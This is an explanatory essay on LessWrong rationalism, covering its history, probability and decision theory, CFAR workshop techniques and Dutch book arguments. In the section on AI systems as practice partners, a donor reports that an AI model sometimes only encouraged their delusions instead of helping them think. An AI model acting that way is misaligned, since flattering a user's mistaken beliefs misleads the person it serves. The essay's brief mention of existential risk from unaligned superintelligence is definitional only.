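# LessWrong rationalism: training human thought, the ideal-agent model and the risk from advanced AI

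## What LessWrong rationalism is and the ideas it starts from

LessWrong rationalism is a social and intellectual movement that grew out of a few blogs in the late 2000s. It centres on LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its in-person community is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. Members try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions. They take their standard of good thinking from mathematics, chiefly probability theory and decision theory (the theory of how to choose under uncertainty), and they draw on psychological research into errors in human judgement. Many also believe that artificial intelligence could become far more capable than people, that this could end in catastrophe, and that learning to think well is part of preparing for it.

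Members are called "rationalists", though LessWrong's reference page *Rationality* notes that many prefer "aspiring rationalist", which states the goal without claiming to have reached it. The page adds that "rationalist" more often refers to any member of the community, however well or badly that person reasons.

The name is also easily confused with the much older philosophical doctrine of rationalism, which holds that reason can supply knowledge independently of the senses. Descartes and Leibniz held versions of it, and empiricists such as Locke and Hume opposed them. The LessWrong movement has no particular stake in that dispute, but if anything it is closer to the empiricists, because it holds that beliefs should change with the evidence. In *Rationalists*, a critic's primer, Kleske (2026) spells the movement with a capital R to distinguish the two, and says that Enlightenment thinkers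 trusted human reason as a faculty, while LessWrong rationalists treat it as broken firmware that needs patching. This contrast is broadly right but slightly too neat, since people have to do the patching by reasoning.

### How the movement formed

Yudkowsky's work on AI led him to teach rationality. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk to humanity from advanced AI. Around 2001 he started SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligent machines. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, its members exasperated him because they could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, hoping to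 build a culture that would keep producing researchers without him.

Yudkowsky began teaching these ideas in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where his main co-author was the economist Robin Hanson. According to Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), the blog was mainly about how people can come to see the world more accurately when wishful thinking, overconfidence and other biases get in the way. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the posts known as the Sequences, later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In early 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, as its first content. They remain the common reference, and in LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator compares knowing their main concepts to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference. Many readers arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length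 fan fiction in which Yudkowsky dramatised the same ideas.

According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012. CFAR runs residential workshops that teach techniques for everyday reasoning. Writing for CFAR in late 2025, Salamon described the format as a four-and-a-half-day retreat with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. She said roughly 1,900 people had attended a programme at least that long. CFAR became largely inactive after 2020. In November 2025 it held its first mainline workshop since 2022, and it has since announced another for autumn 2026.

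LessWrong declined sharply after many core members stopped posting around 2013. Some had moved to the Bay Area and found the community in person, some had other projects, and some wanted their own blogs. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, started Slate Star Codex that year, and much of the audience followed him. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was, in the words of the outline history on the EA Forum, "a fraction of what it had been in its heyday". A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt and relaunched the site in 2017, with full-time developers for the first time, and activity recovered. Alexander's blog has continued since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, which gives some idea of the movement's wider reach, though reading the blog hardly makes someone a rationalist.

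LessWrong also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The two share many people, and effective altruism's funders have paid for rationalist institutions. By June 2022, CFAR had received over $3.5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's own discussion site. LessWrong overlaps even more closely with AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The people who maintain LessWrong write on its welcome page that their main motive is to make the outcomes of powerful AI good. In a comment on the guide for new users, one reader objected that a newcomer who had just learned that the site was about rationality would find mostly posts about AI.

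### Two meanings of "rationality"

Yudkowsky defines two kinds of rationality in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, whatever they are.

He explains the first by comparing a person's beliefs to a map and the world to the territory, an image that recurs throughout the movement's writing. If someone walks into the next room to fetch a book from a bookcase that is not there, their map did not match the territory. Accuracy is the degree to which the two match, and Yudkowsky is content to call that "truth". A person can make their map more likely to be right while still being unsure of it.

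Yudkowsky sometimes calls the second "winning", meaning steering the future towards outcomes that one prefers. The word has caused misunderstandings, and he says he does not mean winning at other people's expense, because a person's values can include the welfare of others. He also does not mean being cold like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. He counts hunches, perceptions and emotions among the processes that form beliefs and goals, and he applies the same standard to them as to spoken arguments.

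Both definitions contain the word "systematically", so reaching a true belief by luck does not count as rational. One reader of the guide for new users raised the case of somebody who feels sure of winning the lottery, buys a ticket and wins. Under the guide's definition the purchase was still not rational, because LessWrong's moderators judge a process of reasoning by how often it leads to true beliefs and good decisions, and buying lottery tickets on a feeling of certainty loses money nearly every time.

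It is not fully settled whether the two kinds of rationality can conflict. A comforting false belief might help someone through an illness, for example. LessWrong's reference page says that a person pursuing instrumental rationality "might even find falsehood useful", but it also warns that it is a trap to think one should give up accuracy for gains elsewhere. The reason is probably that a person would need an accurate view of the matter to know which false beliefs are safe to hold.

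### Why probability theory and decision theory

Suppose a psychologist describes a dull, orderly man named Bill to volunteers and asks how likely various statements about him are. Some volunteers rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". This cannot be right, though it is appealing because accountancy fits the description and jazz does not. If ten out of a hundred men who fit the description play jazz, then at most ten of the hundred are accountants who play jazz. In general, the probability of one thing is never less than the probability of that thing together with another, or P(A) ≥ P(A, B).

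Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it is a standard example of a cognitive bias, a systematic error in human judgement. Yudkowsky asks why the answer counts as an error when the volunteers find it natural. He replies that experimental psychologists rely on two "gold standards", probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for choices. They appeal because they are general. The same rules of probability apply to the location of a bookcase and the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head, although the evidence about Caesar is far more indirect. The rules of decision theory apply to any set of goals.

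He also rests his case on expected results rather than on the definition of "rational". He expects people who revise their beliefs in this way to end up with more accurate maps, so his choice of standard can be challenged with both mathematics and experience. He suggests that a reader who dislikes his use of "rational" can replace it throughout with the nonsense word "foozal", and the essay should lose nothing.

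### Bayes' rule

The rule for revising beliefs is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* introduces it with a medical case. In the example, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. Mammograms come back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. If a woman gets a positive result, how likely is she to have cancer?

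It helps to count people. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but about 950 of them test positive as well. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 come from women with cancer, and 80 / 1,030 is about 7.8%. As a formula, with H for the hypothesis (she has cancer) and E for the evidence (the positive result):

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

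The bar in P(H | E) means "given". P(H), the 1%, is the prior probability, which one held before the test, and P(H | E), the 7.8%, is the posterior probability, which one should hold after it. P(E), about 10.3%, is the overall chance of a positive result, true or false.

How much the belief changes depends on how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did. A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it (80% divided by 9.6%), so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3, raising them from 1:99 to about 1:12. If the disease were very rare, it would still be very improbable after a positive result on the same test.

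A negative result is also evidence. Of the 8,970 women who test negative, 20 have cancer, so a negative result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 1%, the same as before the test. Rationalists call this conservation of expected evidence. In practice, it means that nobody can honestly plan an inquiry that is bound to strengthen a favourite belief, because if one result would support the belief, the opposite result must weaken it.

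Citing earlier studies, Yudkowsky reports that most doctors given the mammogram problem put the answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right. They seem to mistake the 80% detection rate for the answer and forget how rare the disease is. When researchers restate the problem in counts of women, as above, 46% of doctors get it right. So part of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented, though more than half still get it wrong.

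Sceptics usually question the priors, since two people who start from different priors can read the same evidence and disagree. Yudkowsky's answer in the medical case is that a prior is itself right or wrong about the world, and that researchers can check it by studying how common the disease is. That answer is harder to apply to one-off questions, where no such study exists.

### Expected utility and the ideal agent

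To choose between options, an agent needs to consider how much it values each possible outcome as well as how probable that outcome is. Decision theory represents this value as a number called utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 25 units of utility and a gamble with a 30% chance of 100 units and a 70% chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. Since 30 is more than 25, the person should take the gamble according to the theory, even though it will leave them with nothing seven times in ten.

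If the numbers were dollars rather than units of utility, a cautious person could take the sure 25 without breaking any rule, because the hundredth dollar may be worth less to that person than the first. For example, if utility is the square root of money, the sure 25 dollars have a utility of 5, while a 30% chance of 100 dollars has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The theory requires only that people's choices be consistent with one another, whatever their tastes.

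Together, the two standards define the ideal agent, an imagined reasoner whose probabilities are coherent, who updates them by Bayes' rule, and who always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky acknowledges that no human could be like this. For most real problems the full calculation is out of reach, just as it would be for someone trying to predict the stock market by tracking quarks. He says this is why LessWrong is a whole site and not a single page of axioms. In his view, the rest of the art of rationality consists of learning one's own flaws, resisting self-deception and getting into good enough emotional shape to face the truth.

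The mathematics is also unsettled in places. Yudkowsky notes that people dispute how to apply probability theory to puzzles in which the number of observers is uncertain. He adds that decision theorists disagree about what to choose in Newcomb's problem, in which another agent predicts a person's choice before the person makes it. In such cases he falls back on the plainer notions of truth and winning.

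LessWrong's reference page puts somewhat less emphasis on bias than the movement did in its early years. It acknowledges that many of the examples in early posts, such as priming (the claim that subtle cues steer behaviour), were discredited when psychologists failed to repeat well-known experiments. According to the page, removing errors is also too narrow an aim, because it would not leave a perfect reasoner. People also have to learn positive skills, such as how far to change their minds in response to evidence.

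### Where AI enters, and where people disagree

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many rationalists think that an unaligned superintelligence would pose such a risk. In arguing this, they use the ideal agent, which began as a standard for human thought, as a rough forecast of what a very capable machine would be like.

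A person can accept every definition given so far and still reject most of what the movement has built on them. One dispute is whether essays, exercises and workshops make people reason better in their own lives or only teach them the vocabulary. Another is whether minds come to resemble the expected-utility agent as they grow more capable, or succeed by other means. The last is whether the people in the movement, who set out to see the world accurately, have judged AI well.

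## The case that thinking can be trained

Yudkowsky's argument for training starts from the fact that nobody can carry out the full mathematics. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, he says this leaves "a whole further art" to finding the truth from inside a human mind. A doctor might know Bayes' rule well but fail to notice, at the end of a long shift, that it applies to a test result. Someone else might apply it easily to patients but never think of applying it to their own failing business. People can't learn from a theorem when to stop and check, or how to stay curious about an answer they are afraid of.

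Yudkowsky compared rationality to a martial art in a 2006 essay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, the essay presents rationality as a technique to be trained, which builds on mental machinery that all humans have. If the comparison holds, anyone can start training, but knowing about a technique is very different from being able to use it.

### The basketball argument

Many people who accept the research on biases doubt that anyone can overcome them. One was Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose experiments supplied much of the material for the Sequences. In *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019), the blogger Jacob Falkovich recalls an interview in which Kahneman described one bias after another. After each one, the interviewer asked how people could do better, and Kahneman answered that they don't, and that decades of telling them had changed nothing.

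Falkovich replies with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone on Earth forgot overnight that people can practise basketball. They would keep playing for fun, but nobody would coach or drill. Geneticists studying the game would attribute good shooting to inherited coordination, and economists would attribute it to professional salaries. A critic would point out that the benefit of a one-hour lesson for schoolchildren had worn off after a month. A specialist in shooting errors would report that writing a book about them had hardly improved his own shot. The experts would eventually advise the league to fit larger hoops. Falkovich is mocking "nudges", changes to people's surroundings that lead them to choose better without thinking any better. Most of the experts' findings would be accurate, but they would still be wrong about what years of practice could do.

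This is a good argument against concluding that thinking is fixed from the failure of lectures and short courses to change it. It cannot show that thinking is trainable, because in a world without trainers a fixed trait, such as adult height, would look much the same as a trainable one. Basketball is also unusually easy to practise, because a player sees at once whether the ball went in. A person who chooses a career may wait years for the result and never learns how the alternative would have gone.

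Falkovich expects the gains from training to be small and to compound. At 3% a year, a person would be about a quarter better after eight years (1.03⁸ ≈ 1.27), and someone who started at 18 would be three times as good at 55. Other people would hardly notice the early gains. To show this, he used data from a survey of Scott Alexander's readers and hypothetically raised the income of everyone who had come from LessWrong by 25%. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income moved from −0.01 to 0.02. Alexander, who doubts that the training does much for success in life, had guessed that the true correlation was closer to 0.1 than to 1. Falkovich calculated that even 0.1 would require those readers' incomes to triple. So a gain that would delight anyone who got it might not show up in a survey. But the survey would look about the same if there were no gain at all, and Falkovich assumed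 the 3% rather than measuring it.

### From reading to practice

Falkovich adds that most of the movement's readers have never trained their thinking. Only 7% of respondents to the most recent LessWrong survey had attended a CFAR workshop, and he suspects that many people read the site to put off work. Members had made similar complaints for years.

In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, asked why capable people pursue their goals so badly. One example, borrowed from another member, was an aspiring comedian who prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Her answer was that most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work. She compared this to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test. A hidden fear of success isn't needed to explain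 the failure, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. She listed eight things that people don't do automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve, asking how they could tell if they had achieved it, and testing several methods to find the best. She wrote that many people go through long training "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries.

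She also explained that good advice changes so little because the part of the mind that can follow an argument has only weak control over the part that drives behaviour. A person can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be unable to step onto it calmly. Walking across it many times helps. If she is right, training has to change habits and feelings as well as stated opinions. *Humans are not automatically strategic — “inner work” edition* (2026) extends her argument to people who are trying to improve their emotional lives, and compares them with someone who wants to learn Chinese and downloads the language app Duolingo.

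A popular comment under Salamon's essay applied her argument to LessWrong itself. The commenter complained that members enjoyed analysing biases but avoided the dull trial and error of correcting them, and that an hour on a good time-management site would teach more. The same critic later added that most people lack the ability to keep their attention on the things they have decided matter, and that reading a blog, with its stream of pleasant distractions, might make them worse at this while giving them a feeling of progress. Real practice, in the critic's view, would take effort and would probably need groups that met in person and teachers who earned a living from it. One newcomer disagreed, saying that within an hour the site had answered questions they couldn't answer alone, which is a real benefit, though of a kind that a good library also provides.

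Workshops were the movement's main answer to this criticism. CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). When a reader asked why it had gone back to retreats in 2025 instead of trying weekly courses or coaching, Salamon replied that guests need about two days to settle in, and that they get only a little more from seven days than from four and a half. She also said she had struggled with techniques that Andrew Critch, another co-founder, had tutored her in for hours. She understood them only when she watched him teach a class, where he slowed down and she could see other people try them in their own ways.

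Shorter formats also have supporters. *Retrospective on Teaching Rationality Workshops*, a local organiser's account of afternoon classes, describes them as cheap to run and reports that participants retained some of the material without much follow-up. The organiser also doubted that CFAR's way of presenting rationality suits everybody.

### Bugs and trigger-action plans

CFAR's handbook presents the techniques as the product of about five years of development. Each class in the handbook begins with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the staff are in the technique and where it came from. These notes are useful because some techniques have much more research behind them than others.

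Before any classes, participants write a bugs list. "Bug" is the programmer's word for a fault, and here it means anything in a person's life that they would like to go better, such as a drawer that sticks, a habit of arriving late or a growing doubt about their career. The list gives participants real problems to practise on, and the small ones matter because a person can find out within days whether a fix worked.

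Someone who runs late or doesn't exercise enough might use a trigger-action plan, which ties a small action to something that will happen anyway. CFAR adapted it from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on "implementation intentions". The handbook chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* introduces the idea with the *Sphex* wasp, which drags a paralysed insect to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the insect inside. When the nineteenth-century entomologist Jean Henri Fabre moved the insect a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times in a row. Her behaviour looked like planning but was a chain of if-then responses. People also follow such chains, as when a buzz makes them reach for their phone, and they can often change the outcome by changing one link.

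Making a plan takes four steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as getting more exercise.
2. Pick a trigger that will occur naturally. "When I go into the building" is vague, so the chapter recommends the feel of the metal door handle.
3. Decide on an action to follow it, such as looking towards the stairs.
4. Rehearse the link by imagining the whole sequence, ideally ten times with eyes closed.

In step 3, the person only has to look at the stairs. CFAR used to teach "take the stairs" instead, but when staff followed up, they found that participants had often trained themselves to touch the handle, take the lift and feel guilty all the way up. Looking at the stairs takes no willpower, and it reminds the person of the goal while they can still act on it. If they have looked at the stairs for two weeks and never climbed them, the trigger is working and the problem is the chosen action or some inner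 reluctance, for which CFAR has other techniques.

The research behind this technique is fairly strong. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, people who used implementation intentions did 0.65 standard deviations better on average than people in control groups. If results follow a bell curve, the average user did better than about 74% of the controls. Gollwitzer and a colleague note that the method helps less when people are not very committed to the goal. The studies tested the psychologists' method on its own, and a workshop that teaches it in an hour among many other things may do less.

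### The inner simulator

The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for a person's intuitive sense of how things usually go. It lets people catch a falling pen without calculating its path, or see that a friend is upset from how they enter a room. It produces feelings and expectations rather than the arguments that deliberate reasoning produces. It is reliable only where the person has relevant experience. Many drivers slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. Intuition also handles large numbers badly. People offer about as much money to save 8,000 birds as to save 800,000.

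*Murphyjitsu*, another handbook chapter, shows how to use this sense to find the weak points in a plan. The name comes from Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. For example, a person who wants to apply to a school next autumn writes down steps concrete enough to picture, including the very next one, spending half an hour on the school's website this evening. Then they imagine getting a message from the future that months have passed without progress, and ask themselves how surprised they are.

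If the news would shock them, they can go ahead. Otherwise, they ask what must have happened, and they often think of an answer quickly, such as that they got home tired and hungry and watched television. They then change the plan to prevent that, perhaps with a trigger-action plan in which the squeak of the bedroom chair reminds them to open the website. They repeat the process until failure would really surprise them.

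Just asking what could go wrong seems to work less well. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. They estimated 48.6 days on average and took 55.5. Other researchers found that people think of more plausible routes to an outcome when they imagine it has already happened than when they treat it as a possibility. This supports the central step of Murphyjitsu. CFAR's instructors say they have strong anecdotes but no formal research for the procedure as a whole.

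### Goal factoring and double crux

The first two techniques help people carry out a plan, and goal factoring helps them decide whether the plan is worthwhile. The handbook's *Goal Factoring* opens with someone at home after a hard week. A friend has invited them to a party, but they have leftovers in the fridge and a film they have been hoping to watch. Most people would weigh the party against the evening in and pick one.

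*Goal Factoring*, a lesson in the thirty-day online course Hammertime, teaches readers to break an action down into the goals it serves and the aversions they have to it. Someone choosing between a friend's party and a film at home might want to see the friend and show support, but dislike the noise and the late night. They then look for a new set of actions that would achieve all the goals and avoid what they dislike. They could go to the party for the first hour and then go home to the film, or invite the friend over to watch it on Sunday. They might also find that they wanted to go only to avoid seeming rude, in which case a kind message could be enough. CFAR says that it did not derive the technique from any particular body of psychological research, and rates the evidence for it as "anecdotally strong".

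Double crux applies a similar idea to disagreements between people. A crux is a belief that, if it turned out to be wrong, would change a person's mind about the question. A double crux is one belief that does this for both sides. For example, two parents might disagree about whether their daughter should change schools. The father is in favour because she is bored in mathematics, and the mother is against it because the girl would lose her friends. Each parent asks what would change their own mind, instead of arguing about which concern matters more. The father realises he would drop the idea if the present school could give her harder work, and the mother realises she would accept the move if it could not. Their double crux is whether the school can do this, which they can settle by asking the teacher.

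The handbook's *Appendix Jargon Dictionary* lists double crux as a way of resolving disagreement "by converging on a shared model of reality". Both people need to give their real reasons, which is hard when one of them expects to lose. Some disagreements also have no double crux, because each side has many small reasons, none of them decisive, or because the two people want different things.

### Calibration

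Falkovich's basketball players can count the shots they make. People can score their beliefs in a similar way by measuring calibration, the match between how confident they say they are and how often they are right. To practise, a person writes down claims with a probability for each, waits for the answers, and works out a score.

The Brier score is a common way to score probability estimates. Each claim counts as 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the stated probabilities, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

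Suppose somebody is 90% sure of each of ten claims, and seven turn out to be true. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each false one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, so the overconfident person did no better than that.

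Because the errors are squared, people get their best expected score by stating the confidence they really have, and they cannot improve it by sounding bolder or more cautious. If a fraction q of the claims are true and a person gives them all the same probability p, the score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q.

Good calibration alone does not make someone well informed. The person who says 70% ten times is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished the true claims from the false ones. Someone who gave 100% to five claims, all true, and 40% to the other five, two of them true, would be just as well calibrated and score 0.12. So scored practice can reward both knowing more and admitting what one does not know. But it only works for questions that eventually get a clear answer, which leaves out many of the decisions people care about most.

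### What changed in the workshops of 2025

CFAR's November 2025 workshop kept the format of earlier ones. Participants had roughly eight hours of class a day, mostly in groups of about eight, and nearly everyone stayed at the same venue. CFAR had announced a price of $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income, with refunds for people who decided afterwards that it had not been worth it. The instructors now work very part-time, whereas full-time staff did most of the teaching before 2020.

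CFAR describes the content as about two-thirds old and one-third new. The old part includes the bugs list and the four techniques explained above. It also includes Focusing, a method from psychotherapy for putting a vague bodily feeling into words, and a rule against calling a problem impossible before working on it for five minutes by the clock. On the last day, guests spent three and a half hours on Questing, which they rated above every other activity. One person, the "hero", worked on any problem they liked for about ten minutes while a "sidekick" helped as directed, and then they swapped.

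Most of the new material comes under the heading of "honoring who-ness". In *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), Salamon admits that CFAR has no technical definition of "who-ness", and offers "pride", "ego", "spark" and "authorship" as alternatives. She means things that are hard to explain if people consist only of beliefs and goals. For example, people often have more energy for a project after someone notices a detail they worked hard on. A person halfway through a game of Go has connected hopes and worries about the board, and loses something if a work call ends the game for good. Salamon thinks much useful work lacks this kind of energy more than it lacks time or money.

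Salamon added the new thread because she had come to think that people could use rationality techniques to override parts of themselves they did not understand. For instance, someone might use trigger-action plans to drill themselves into working longer hours on a project they had quietly stopped believing in. CFAR told guests in its notice for a June 2025 pilot that people are "organic wholes", and that the instructors would try not to trample on this with their "rationality practices". For the same reason, CFAR has not brought back Internal Double Crux, an exercise in which a person mediates between two of their own conflicting motives. Salamon thinks it often does harm. She also has doubts about CFAR's culture in its earlier years.

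The new classes are more practical than the name suggests. One is about pride in one's work, and another draws on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. A third teaches a standard finding from Kahneman's research, that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Participants wrote down the easy questions they were using to judge one another, then checked their judgements by talking. The exercise is useful because it gives quick feedback on a skill that usually gets none. But "Who-ness" is so loosely defined that it would be hard to tell whether a workshop had increased it.

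CFAR's announcement of its new workshops also advised anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to speak to their psychiatrist first, because intensive work on one's own mind may set off an episode. Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook and left CFAR in 2019, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He said some staff could not be relied on to put participants' interests first. He also said he had had no contact with CFAR since leaving and could not predict what the new workshops would be like.

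### AI systems as practice partners

Some rationalists now use AI systems to help with these techniques. One donor who welcomed CFAR's return argued that from 2026 onward, becoming more rational would increasingly mean learning to work with AI tools. The donor had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build adjustable timelines for planning backwards from a goal, and found that these made the constraints feel real. The donor also thought AI systems were very good at rough numerical estimates, and mentioned experiments in which AI mediates between people, somewhat as in double crux. The donor had found AI less useful for Focusing, and had noticed that it sometimes helped them think and sometimes only encouraged their delusions.

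EquiStamp has packaged CFAR techniques as "skills", which are instructions that people can install for Claude. The directory page for one of them, *Trigger-Action Planning*, lists a guide for working out why a plan has stopped working, such as when the trigger occurs but the action doesn't follow. It also suggests location-based reminders. CFAR's handbook instead recommends triggers that are close to the behaviour itself, so a toilet flush is a better prompt for flossing than a phone alarm, even if the alarm never fails. Someone who relies on their phone may floss every night without getting any better at noticing the right moment without it.

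## The case for judging thought against an ideal agent

A Brier score depends only on how good people's estimates are, whether they used statistics, long experience or a hunch. Yudkowsky thinks about reasoning in general in much the same way. In his view, people need methods they can carry out, but one method is better than another because it comes closer to an optimum, which exists even if nobody can reach it.

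Yudkowsky calls this law-thinking in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). He contrasts it with toolbox-thinking, whose supporters, such as the writer David Chapman, see rationality as a set of methods for different situations with no ultimate standard above them. Yudkowsky wants people to be able to think in both ways. He complains that when he describes an ideal, toolbox-thinkers tend to take it as a recipe that everyone should follow all the time.

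### The maze and the engine

Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of claims. Descriptive claims are about what is true, normative claims are about what would be ideal, and prescriptive claims are about what somebody should actually do. He illustrates them with a maze.

If there is a way through a maze, some path is the shortest, and that path is ideal for a walker who cares only about distance. But "take the shortest path" is useless advice to someone who cannot see over the walls. A walker with a poor memory would do better with the left-hand rule, which means keeping the left hand on the wall while walking. The rule works if the walls connect the entrance to the exit.

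Suppose the owner of the maze truthfully tells the walker at a junction that the shortest path goes right. The walker should still turn left, because if they let go of the wall, they might put their hand on a detached block of wall and circle it for ever. So good advice can differ from the ideal at a particular junction. The ideal is still worth knowing, because a walker who realises that shorter paths exist might write a phone app that maps the maze. The app would be an improvement because its paths are shorter, and anyone can check this without knowing how the app works.

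The best path, unlike the shortest, also depends on the traveler. The shortest path may include stairs, which makes it a bad route for someone in a wheelchair. Yudkowsky concedes that some enthusiasts for ideals forget this, and that others mistake their current recipe for the ideal itself.

His other comparison is with heat engines. In the 1820s the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the largest share of heat that any engine could turn into work. The limit is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. For an engine running between 800 K and 300 K, it is 62.5%. The limit applies whether or not an engine's designer knows about it, and nobody can build an engine that reaches it. But engineers whose engine converts 40% of its heat into work can use the limit to see how much room they have for improvement, and they can look for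 causes of the shortfall, such as heat escaping from the combustion chamber.

These comparisons explain what a law of thought would be, but they do not show that one exists. Distance and heat are easy to measure, whereas it is far from obvious that beliefs and choices have a single optimum, or that probability theory and expected utility describe it. Yudkowsky relies on coherence theorems to support both claims. These theorems show that an agent who breaks certain rules of belief or choice can be led into a sure loss or a dominated choice, meaning one that does worse than some available alternative whatever happens.

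### Dutch books

Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. If they treat their confidence as a fair price, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20, exactly one ticket will return $1, so they will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the person were only 40% sure of each outcome, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 80 cents, and they would have to pay out $1.

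The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that people are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss, if their prices break any of three rules: no probability is negative, a logical certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, which is roughly that no Dutch book can be made against someone whose prices obey the rules. The argument needs this result because otherwise obeying the rules might offer no protection.

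A longer Dutch book, which Yudkowsky works through in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), yields the rule for conditional probability. Put in terms of the weather, someone trades in three kinds of ticket, each with a payout of $10:

- A ticket on rain costs $6.
- A ticket on the cricket match being off if it rains costs $7, with a refund if it stays dry.
- A ticket on both rain and no match costs $2.

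A bookmaker sells this person the first two tickets and buys the third from them. If it stays dry, the person loses $4. If it rains, they lose $1, whether or not the match goes ahead. They could have avoided this by pricing the third ticket at $4.20, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In general, P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A). P(A, B) also equals P(B) × P(A | B), so setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' rule.

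This shows how a person's prices should fit together today, but showing that they should revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule tomorrow takes a further argument. Suppose the person would pay 70 cents today for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains and the match is called off, and is refunded if it doesn't rain. Once rain has started, they would sell that ticket for 50 cents. A bookmaker who knows this sells them the ticket and buys it back if it rains, so the person loses 20 cents. The bookmaker also sells them, for 6 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains. The person now loses 16 cents if it rains and 6 cents if it doesn't. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) rejects arguments of this kind, which draw conclusions about rational belief from how a rational agent would behave over time. The argument also requires the bookmaker to know in advance how the person will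 change their mind.

Even the simple Dutch book argument proves less than it seems to. Someone with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that a generous bookmaker could also use the same inconsistent prices to guarantee that person a profit, which he called a "Czech Book". But he showed that the two arguments need not cancel out, because consistent people can take the sure profits too if they accept bets that are better than fair as well as exactly fair ones.

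Yudkowsky agrees that no sensible person would buy and sell bets at the same price, because whoever takes the other side may know more. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that people prefer more of what they want. That argument still draws a conclusion about what people should believe from a premise about what they want. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that both Dutch books and the related theorems about preference depend on such a link between preference and belief, although preferences do not clearly belong to the study of knowledge.

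A more awkward problem is that the ideal agent is never unsure about mathematics, while people have limited time to calculate. Suppose someone without a computer must say whether a certain forty-digit number is prime. It seems reasonable to answer "50%". But logic alone settles whether the number is prime, so a bookmaker who knows the answer can guarantee a profit from anyone who is less than certain of the truth. It is odd to fault a person for being unsure about a calculation they have not done.

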